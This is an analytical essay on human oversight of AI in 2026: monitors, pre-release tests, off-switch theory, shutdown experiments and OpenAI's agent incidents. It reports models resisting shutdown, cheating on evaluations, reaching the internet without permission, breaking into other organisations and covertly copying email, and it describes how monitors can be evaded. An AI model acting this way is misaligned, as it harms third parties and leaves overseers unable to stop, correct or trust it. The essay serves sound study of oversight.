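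Probes are already in use. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which probes look for suspicious patterns, other models review the reasoning and tool use, and AI investigators then read the full record to decide whether a person is needed. When OpenAI replayed the records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face through this system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI already knew about the attack when it built the system, so a live case from September is more convincing. In that case, the system took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet during training, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. Neither result shows how much the probes contributed,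 since the other layers were running too.

A probe is good at finding what its builders had examples of. It may react to something that usually accompanies deception, such as hesitant wording, and fail when one occurs without the other. It also doesn't explain why the model acted as it did. A fuller explanation would have to trace how one pattern of activations produces the next. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues thought it would take further breakthroughs to turn such work into a reliable tool for overseeing agents.

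Researchers have had more success when they train a model to have a hidden goal and ask others to find it. Jordan Taylor, who co-wrote AISI's *Loss of Oversight* after 25 interviews with experts, says in a personal comment that investigators can usually find such goals if the model is aware of them, for example by examining its internals. Taylor calls present oversight "Not great, not terrible", and suspects that we may be "playing on easy-mode". These tests support his caution, because investigators could check their answers only because someone had planted the goal. With an ordinary model, nobody knows whether there is a hidden goal, so finding nothing is hard to interpret.

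### Tests before release

Developers can also put a model in a made-up situation before release, such as an office where it could cheat unnoticed, and see what it does. This is informative only if the model would do the same in a real office. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, weakens that assumption because the model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

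Models now often express suspicion that they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. Exame reports that OpenAI examined six models in November 2026 and found written suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes it analysed from real coding work. The models therefore seem able to distinguish tests from real work to some extent. Exame also notes that a written suspicion doesn't prove that a model changed its behaviour. A model could also suspect a test without writing it down.

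OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the work, from oversight gaming, which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result was supposed to show. OpenAI warns that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. It also found that agents write noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor, which changes what people see.

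METR found a related weakness in tests of ability when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

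| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Its suite contains few long tasks, and excluding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the most informative tasks, so the middle estimate could be anything from under two working days to more than five working years. METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, but it based this on the general trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR has published newer time horizons, but a suite with few long tasks will have the same problem whenever a model completes most of them or cheats on them.

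Evaluators can also miss cheating, so AISI treats the number of cases it finds as a lower bound. In one of its cyber tests, which staff had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. A security alert revealed the attempt, which did no damage.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught Sol's misconduct. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch cheating and attempts to hide evidence, it would probably also have caught something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. This reasoning is sound but limited, and METR accepts its uncomfortable consequence that if a later model shows far fewer faults, developers may have corrected them or the model may have learned to evade detection.

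### What outsiders can see

Customers have the least information about an AI system. They can log what an agent does on their own systems and run their own tests, but they usually can't read the model's activations or its full chain of thought. If developers published the chain of thought, users might report problems. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend this, because a company whose customers read the reasoning would be tempted to train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. If a model's weights are public, anyone with the skill and the computers can examine its activations and full chain of thought, but not how other people are using their copies.

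Outside evaluators can see more, but the developer sets the terms. To evaluate Sol, METR received access to the raw chain of thought, a version without some safeguards, and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the published text, and METR says readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI also gave AISI full chains of thought, but temporarily required it to process them only with OpenAI's own models. According to Exame, AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The requirement also prevented AISI from using a monitor from a different company, an obvious remedy for shared blind spots.

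Only the developer of a closed model can routinely combine its activations, its full reasoning, its training history and the records of incidents inside the company. An evaluator would need much of that material to find out whether a model is becoming safer or just better at evading the monitors. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot settle this question, because answering it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

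## Can people stop or correct an AI system that goes wrong?

Suppose a monitor correctly reports that an agent is getting into computers it has no permission to use. The report prevents harm only if someone reads it in time and has a working way to halt the agent, such as revoking its passwords or switching off its machine. The agent must also not resist being halted, and the organisation must be willing to accept the interruption.

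Any one of these can fail while the others work. Ana's stop button works, but her agent can delete 300 addresses before she reads the log line. A developer that has published a model's weights may notice misuse at once but be unable to switch off other people's copies. A manager with a reliable alarm and a working switch may put off stopping the system until the Christmas sales are over.

Stopping a system doesn't correct it either. If Ana halts her agent halfway, the shop has 20,000 addresses in each database and someone has to sort them out. The agent may also make the same mistake tomorrow unless she changes its instructions or the developer retrains the model.

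### The off-switch game

A system that chooses its actions to achieve a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can achieve few goals once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to give such a system a reason to let people switch it off. In this model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, so that she can switch it off if she objects.

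Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that she knows whether it is good or bad but the robot doesn't. If the robot acts immediately, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers to a human who never errs, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best to leave its off switch alone and defer to her, which gains 4 over acting immediately. It would gain nothing by deferring if it already knew that the action was good.

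Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

That is 5 if she errs one time in ten and 3 if she errs three times in ten. At e = 0.4 it is 2, the same as acting without her, and at higher error rates the robot does better to bypass her. The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad. When the stakes are equal, as here, the robot should defer only if the human is wrong less often than the robot would be if it went ahead without her.

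This complicates oversight of more capable systems. If a better robot is 95% sure that its action is good, deferring to a human serves its goal only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. The robot's goal hasn't changed, and 5% of its actions still do harm, but it now has a reason to bypass any overseer who is wrong 10% of the time.

It also matters which mistakes the human makes. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers let through about 86% of the dangerous commands. If an overseer misses that many bad actions but allows every good one, the robot still has no reason to bypass her, because she blocks a few bad ones. But the robot does worse whenever she blocks a good action. With the original odds, if she lets 86% of bad actions through, deferring beats acting only if she blocks fewer than about 9% of the good ones. An inattentive overseer who also sometimes blocks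 good actions could easily exceed that limit.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot does. Even a robot helping a perfectly rational human may then do best to avoid shutdown. For example, the robot may know that an alarming noise is harmless, while the human hears only the noise and would switch the robot off.

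### Corrigibility

Overseers would prefer a system that accepts correction even when it calculates that they are wrong. In 2015, Soares and colleagues called such a system corrigible, meaning that it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents by default have incentives to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes this definition and compares an incorrigible system to a crafty employee who uses legal technicalities or manipulates his colleagues to block every attempt to fire him.

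The robot in the off-switch game accepts correction only while its beliefs are roughly right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programmer's error in the robot's model of what people value can remove its incentive to obey. Suppose a bug makes the robot certain that its action is worth +10. It then values acting at 10 and deferring to its human overseer at 10 − 10e, where e is the chance that she wrongly switches it off. If e is even slightly above zero, the robot will bypass her, although this is the kind of bug she would need the switch for. Carey would prefer systems that obey under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly, though he finds difficulties with simple versions of this too.

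Another idea is to compensate the system for being switched off. If a robot expects a reward of 6 from carrying on, its designers could make shutdown worth 6 as well, so that it would have no reason to interfere with its off button. The amount has to be exactly right. If shutdown is worth 5, the robot still gains by preventing it, and if shutdown is worth 7, the robot gains by getting someone to press the button. The reward it expects from carrying on also changes as it works, so the compensation would have to change too.

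The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that this problem is quite general. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his six assumptions. One is that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Another is that it plans by reasoning backwards from the last decision. The agent also cares only about the chances of different outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. Under these assumptions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it expects to achieve more by staying on, and will try to cause shutdown if it expects to achieve more by being off.

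*The Law of Stop* (2026) points out a trade-off in Thornley's theorems. An agent is more useful if it distinguishes finely between options and works patiently towards distant results. But these qualities can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the shutdown button, because it will notice small advantages in staying on and give weight to benefits that arrive much later.

Designers can try to avoid the conclusion by giving up one of the assumptions. For example, they could build an agent that objects to tampering itself, whatever it would gain. Thornley himself proposes agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent would prefer a good hour of work to a bad hour, but would have no preference between an hour and a day, so it would have no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown. Designers could also penalize tampering so heavily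 that the agent would never benefit from it overall. *The Law of Stop* cites work by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, who think this penalty should be infinitely larger than anything the agent could gain from its task.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most goals an idealised agent could have, the best strategy tends to avoid shutdown. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leaves ten others open. An agent that ranks all eleven at random will prefer the shutdown outcome only one time in eleven. How much this predicts about real agents is disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what happens under most possible goals is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave. Developers don't pick goals at random. The paper also argues that feasible technical fixes could remove the threat, and that avoiding shutdown falls well short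 of pursuing a goal to the point of catastrophe. Developers therefore can't assume that a system will accept correction or infer from the proof that it will resist, so they have to test it.

### Experiments on shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language models simple tasks and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, and several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, subverted the mechanism. The rate differed greatly between models, and the highest was 97%, in trials where Palisade had explicitly told the model not to interfere.

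Critics replied that the instructions were ambiguous. The models were told both to finish the tasks and to allow the shutdown, and had to guess which took priority. They resisted much less when the instructions clearly put the shutdown first, which is good evidence against the idea that they wanted to survive. The study's title, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), also points to unfinished work as the cause.

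The reply is only partly reassuring for an overseer. It suggests that developers can reduce the problem with clearer instructions and better training. But users often give agents conflicting orders, and when someone urgently needs an agent to stop, it helps them little to know that the agent disabled the switch to finish its task.

All the models named are now old, and Palisade's tasks were artificial. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) describes a way to turn any trajectory (the record of an agent's steps through a task) into a shutdown test. Evaluators could use such a method to interrupt agents during realistic work, where people would need to stop them.

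Diligence also contributed to the most serious incident of 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on 898 cybersecurity tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI is now extending its training to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which should leave overseers with fewer problems to catch.

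### What overseers noticed in 2026

The incident is a useful test of human oversight because OpenAI has published a detailed timeline. The September dates in the table come from The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* and the Press Trust of India, and the other dates come from OpenAI.

| What OpenAI's agents did | When it began | Who noticed | When OpenAI's leaders understood | When outsiders learned of it |
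|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | 12 May (messages), 26 May (internet) | An internal team, in late May | After 19 July | Full account on 26 August |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Broke further into OpenAI's own research systems | 13 July | OpenAI's security monitoring, on 19 July | 19 to 20 July | Full account on 26 August |
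| Reached the internet during training | 20 September | OpenAI | 20 September | By 25 September |

Somebody at OpenAI saw an early warning sign more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it did not reach the people who needed it. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. The security team opened an incident, closed one of the routes the agents had used, and rebuilt the service. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know that the agents were communicating, or what it meant. OpenAI restarted the tests, and on 8 July, the day it finished rebuilding the service, the agents regained internet access and began exchanging messages again. The team had the power to correct the fault, but it corrected too little because it didn't know what was wrong.

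Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. The alarm flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI, and investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI then told the public within a day, so most of the delay came before the company understood what had happened.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It also left out other safeguards that it gives customers, perhaps because it assumed that nothing could get out of an internal test. In a later experiment, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT.

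Other developers had incidents too. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also mentions reports of misbehaviour by Google's AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity more broadly and informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Such a review can find incidents only after it is too late to stop them.

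### The pauses, and how they ended

OpenAI's staff were able to stop the agents when they finally began halting the tests on 19 July, and the company's account mentions no agent that resisted. They also quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company immediately paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume.

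OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on 18 August. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when OpenAI published its account of the incident on 26 August.

OpenAI paused again after a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September, this time stopping both training and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed both on 1 October, after fixing weaknesses and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some succeeded. It now trains these models without live internet access and plans to continue until better safeguards justify a change, though Engadget notes that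 it hasn't described those safeguards.

In late September OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. The pauses in training have also ended, leaving new restrictions and procedures in place.

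One of those procedures makes pausing the default when people are unsure. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, the system pages several teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Previously, somebody had to be convinced that there was a problem before the activity was paused. OpenAI also aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so an agent could still run for about an hour before anyone stops it. The company eventually wants software to shut down severe cases automatically. That would save time, but people would then oversee the shutdown rules instead of deciding each case.

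### Two readings of the same year

These events can support the view that people are still able to stop AI systems. OpenAI halted its agents, interrupted training twice at considerable cost and gave up a planned release while competing hard with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents the pauses and the abandoned release as decisions to take more time when a model did not yet meet the company's safety standards. It also says each stage of development now requires a safety review before the next can begin.

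Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, sees the events differently. He says in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure. The same article cites a United Nations panel that defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI's staff could stop the agents once they knew what was happening, but they didn't know for about two months, so their control is hard to call reliable by the panel's standard.

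The two readings mostly describe different parts of the process. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face and left before OpenAI noticed, so OpenAI's ability to stop them did not help Hugging Face. OpenAI did better in September, when it detected and contained the model's internet access the same day. GPT-6.1 Astra best supports the optimistic reading, because OpenAI held it back before customers could use it. However, part of the stated reason was how well the model communicated with users, which is partly a matter of quality.

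A few incidents at one company can't show how quickly people will detect the next one. Outsiders also have only partial evidence that OpenAI has fixed the underlying problems. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

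An AI system can fail before anyone has a chance to stop it. Hindustan Times describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Nobody was harmed, but if an agent ran such a script within seconds of writing it, an alert half an hour later would come too late.

### When stopping becomes too expensive

Even a prompt alarm and a working off switch don't help if stopping the system costs the organisation too much. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent process all its orders, and stopping the agent for a day costs £20,000. If an alarm has a one in 60 chance of being right and a real fault would cost £300,000, ignoring the alarm costs £5,000 on average, so a manager who compares the two costs will ignore it. If employees could still process most orders by hand, so that a day's interruption cost only £2,000, the same manager would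 stop the agent.

The off switch is the same in both cases, but the shop now depends more on the agent. This can happen without anyone deciding to give up control. The shop doesn't replace an employee who leaves, the others forget how to process orders, and new software works only while the agent is running. Each step saves money and makes the next interruption more expensive. Other businesses may come to rely on the shop, and they will press it to keep the agent on. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, switching the agent off would still be a real option, but an increasingly unattractive one.

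OpenAI's pauses give some idea of what stopping costs a developer. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it covers. These are small expenses for a company that Bloomberg says is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Delay may well have cost OpenAI more, since Anthropic, which competes with it for business customers, was about to go public.

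But these systems were fairly easy to stop. OpenAI paused research and training but continued its work on products for customers, so no hospital or bank lost a service it relied on. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would, or could, switch off a model that millions of people were using at work.

Organisations can keep shutdown practical by planning for it. They can set up systems so that they can stop one function without stopping everything, keep enough trained people to do the most urgent work, and rehearse an interruption, much as they rehearse a power cut. A rehearsal would also show which other systems fail when the agent stops. These preparations cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong and they appear to bring no benefit.

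Safety work may come to depend on AI in the same way. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the company then had to stop all its models because it no longer trusted any of them, it would also switch off most of its defences, and would need people or simpler software to take over.

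## Is there a level of capability beyond which oversight must fail?

Keeping people ready to take over from AI makes sense only if they could still do the job. Some researchers expect AI systems to become so capable that no preparation would be enough. The claim that people "cannot" control such systems may mean that control is impossible in principle, that nobody has achieved it yet, or that companies are unlikely to achieve it while careful work puts them at a disadvantage. Each of these claims needs different evidence. OpenAI's July incident is evidence of what companies achieve now. An argument that oversight must fail would have to cover every safeguard anyone could build.

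### A proof from computer science

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that containment is impossible in principle. Its proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program.

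No test can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will do harm. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody has found such a number, and running the program for longer can never prove that it won't stop. Now add a last line that opens the gates of a dam. The new program does harm only if the search ends, so anyone who could tell whether it is harmful could also tell whether the search ends. The same line could be added to any other program, so a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will stop, and that is impossible.

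Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs to a superintelligence (a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any person) by assuming that it could run any program a computer can run, take input as complex as the state of the world, and do at least one harmful thing. They call it containable if a control procedure would stop it whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise, but such a procedure would need the impossible test.

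The proof sets no threshold of capability. An ordinary phone can also run any program that fits in its memory. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use phones every day without a guarantee that no app will start a nuclear war, but they doubt that we could rely on the same "practical safety" with a superintelligence. They may be right, though their doubt is a judgement about how such systems would behave and doesn't follow from the theorem.

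The theorem rules out a test that is right about every program. An overseer can manage without one by refusing whatever she cannot show to be safe, although she will sometimes block something harmless. If she requires every program to finish within an hour, she can run the search for an hour with the dam disconnected and see whether it reaches the last line. This works less well for a system that responds to the outside world, because she would have to try far too many situations.

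Developers can also build systems that are easier to check. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program has some desired property. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that this works for restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling, but they think a superintelligence that could help with epidemics or climate change would have to be free of such restrictions. It may be enough to restrict one part, though. A railway could let an unverified AI propose timetables while a small verified program rejects any that puts two trains on the same stretch of track at once. The program would catch these conflicts however capable the AI was, but it would still accept a timetable that leaves drivers too little rest if nobody had included a rule against that.

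Alfonseca and colleagues use "busy beavers" to illustrate how hard the problem is in practice. These are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible for their size before they stop, and no general method can identify them. When the paper appeared, the record holder among programs with five working states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 programs of that size remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them and proved that the record could not be beaten. People can therefore sometimes answer a particular question even when no method answers all questions of its kind, but this one took decades and concerned programs far simpler than any AI model.

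The paper also argues that we might be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent, because by Rice's theorem no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes that the theorem can in general settle such questions about machines.

### When the system is more capable than its overseer

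Most people who fear a loss of control rely on a less technical argument. A highly capable system can find actions that its overseers have not thought of, and their safeguards cover only the actions they have thought of. If the system's goal differs from theirs, it has a reason to take the actions they missed. Once the gap in ability is wide enough, the system will therefore find a way around the safeguards.

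The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He divides safeguards into those that limit what a system can do and those that shape its goals, and finds weaknesses in both. A completely isolated system would be useless, but a system that can send messages can try to influence whoever reads them. A system told to maximise happiness might destroy all life and run computer simulations of happy thoughts instead.

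Stuart Russell compares humans facing more intelligent AI to gorillas, whose survival now depends on a more intelligent species that never set out to harm them. He doesn't conclude that control is impossible, and proposes building systems that are unsure what people want, like the robot in the off-switch game.

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that the burden of proof is on those who say people can control a superintelligence, and that nobody has met it. He also argues that control conflicts with usefulness, because a more helpful system makes more of the decisions. If a passenger tells a driverless car to stop, a car that obeys literally stops in the middle of the motorway. A more helpful car waits until it can pull over safely, and an even more helpful one guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives on to the next service station.

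Yampolskiy is right that no one has proven that advanced AI can be controlled, but the lack of proof doesn't make control impossible. Aircraft and power stations operate without proof that nothing will go wrong, and engineers learn from accidents. His demand for proof in advance is most reasonable for systems whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

Control and competence also conflict when people delegate to other people. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2020), in *Competence versus control*, study governments that act through intermediaries. The usual theory is that intermediaries are hard to control because they know more than the governments that appoint them and can exploit that. Abbott and colleagues think the intermediaries' power is the more fundamental problem. A competent intermediary has leverage because of the good it can do or the trouble it can cause. Tight control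 reduces that leverage but also makes the intermediary less useful.

Suppose a city gets all its drinking water from one firm. Inspectors may know exactly where the firm cuts corners, but the city can't dismiss the firm without losing its water supply. Better information wouldn't solve this problem, nor would it help a shop that relies on an AI agent for all its orders.

People who argue that oversight need not fail usually point out that institutions govern experts all the time. Patients can't operate on themselves, and few members of parliament could run a central bank, so societies rely on second opinions, licences, audits and courts. But these work partly because experts have rivals of similar ability and something to lose. A surgeon who harms patients can lose her licence and her income, but those penalties would mean nothing to a model, and a second opinion from a related model may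 have the same blind spots. However, overseers can test a thousand copies of an AI system on the same case or restore last month's version, which they can't do with a surgeon. Human institutions show that a gap in expertise alone doesn't defeat oversight, but that evidence comes only from gaps between people.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, deny that control has to match intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that power matters instead, meaning what a system can change in the world, and that people decide how much of it to grant. If Ana's agent has no permission to delete records, greater intelligence doesn't give it that permission. They recommend familiar engineering methods, including audits, fail-safes and giving each system only the access it needs. They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly enough to learn from mistakes.

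OpenAI's agents, however, obtained access in July 2026 that nobody had granted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI hadn't used all its safeguards, so the incident shows careless control rather than the limits of control. That is fair, but it means permissions protect people only as well as somebody enforces them. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, AI did outperform professional fundraisers. The experiment involved only pennies, so it hardly refutes the prediction, but the prediction is now less safe to rely on.

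Their position also has limits. In late 2025 they published a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI rapidly escapes human control. Both sides agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that if an AI much stronger than today's were developed and deployed in the near future, it would not be a normal technology.

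It seems unlikely that all oversight fails at a single level of capability. In Engels and colleagues' games, the same gap in ability produced very different chances of successful oversight, depending on the task. Permissions matter too, since an AI that can only propose train timetables is easier to oversee than an equally capable one that can control the railway signals.

### Work that outruns its overseers

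Oversight could also fail because there is too much to oversee, even if no AI system tries to evade it. This matters most in AI research, which produces the next systems that people will have to oversee. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets. They distinguish this from oversight capacity, the amount of oversight people could provide, because a company may decide not to use all its capacity.

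Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments a week that need review. Its staff have the capacity to review all 100 but review only 80, leaving 20 unreviewed. Then AI agents raise the number of experiments to 400. The agents also free up staff time and provide better tools for checking, so the staff could now review 300 experiments and do review 240. Their capacity has tripled, but the number of unreviewed experiments has grown from 20 to 160.

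The gap could also shrink. If the agents became so reliable that only 200 of the 400 experiments needed review, the gap would close, provided the laboratory reviewed the right ones. Chan and colleagues add that AI agents leave more detailed records than human researchers do, and that a company can monitor them continuously, which people would not accept. They compare automation to the move from assembly language, where programmers spell out each tiny operation, to modern programming languages. Programmers stopped reading every machine instruction but could still build larger programs that did roughly what they intended.

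That comparison is encouraging, but the program that translates their code applies fixed rules that engineers have tested for years, while an AI agent may do the same job differently each time. Chan and colleagues also list reasons why automation could reduce the capacity for oversight. Researchers may lose skills, as Bainbridge predicted, companies may employ fewer researchers, and the results may become harder to understand. The need for oversight could grow at the same time, because if each new model is a bigger advance, the decision to build it carries more risk.

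Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of this research as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborates with people on more than 90% of the work, and it does none of the work fully autonomously.

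The 26% is a rough measure. Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The figure also counts tasks without showing which matter most, so an agent could lead thousands of routine tasks while people still make every decision that shapes the next model.

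People see little of the work that AI agents do at Anthropic. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another automatic system reads the records afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand for further automated review. About 100,000 records are flagged each week, and about 50 of those are passed to people. Through this channel, people look at no more than about one record in a million. That could be enough if the automatic systems select the right records, but the number of blocked actions doesn't indicate how many harmful ones got through.

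Chan and colleagues propose more direct tests. A company could instruct an AI to sabotage its research in a controlled experiment and count how many attempts its monitors catch. It could also compare the share of defects in finished work under different levels of review, which would come closer to measuring the gap.

Outside evidence suggests the pace has increased. In its autumn assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but that this estimate is also very uncertain. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR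 treated as very weak evidence. METR also warned that its measure favours tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

People at Anthropic still direct most of this research and use AI mainly as an assistant. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, and it found that the company's public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The threshold gives people time to prepare only if they recognise when a model has crossed it.

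### The price of being careful

Faster AI also makes human review look slower by comparison. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the slow parts of a process limit how much you gain by speeding up the rest.

Suppose a change to a program takes eight hours to write and two to review. Skipping the review saves a fifth of the time. If AI then writes the same change in 48 minutes, the whole job takes 2 hours 48 minutes, and skipping the review saves about 70%. The review is as useful as before and takes the same two hours, but a competitor who skips it now gains much more.

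The core of the argument from competition is that each developer has a reason to cut oversight, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. Oversight slows a developer down, the first to release a better model wins customers and investors, and nobody can easily see whether a rival is being careful. If they all cut oversight, none gains a lead and everyone faces more risk.

Developers benefit from being careful. Few businesses want an agent that deletes their records, and OpenAI lost weeks of training because of its incidents. But harm to its own customers affects a company more than harm to strangers. Hugging Face, the victim in July, had no say in how carefully OpenAI ran its tests. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can slow down despite competition, at least for a few weeks after something goes wrong.

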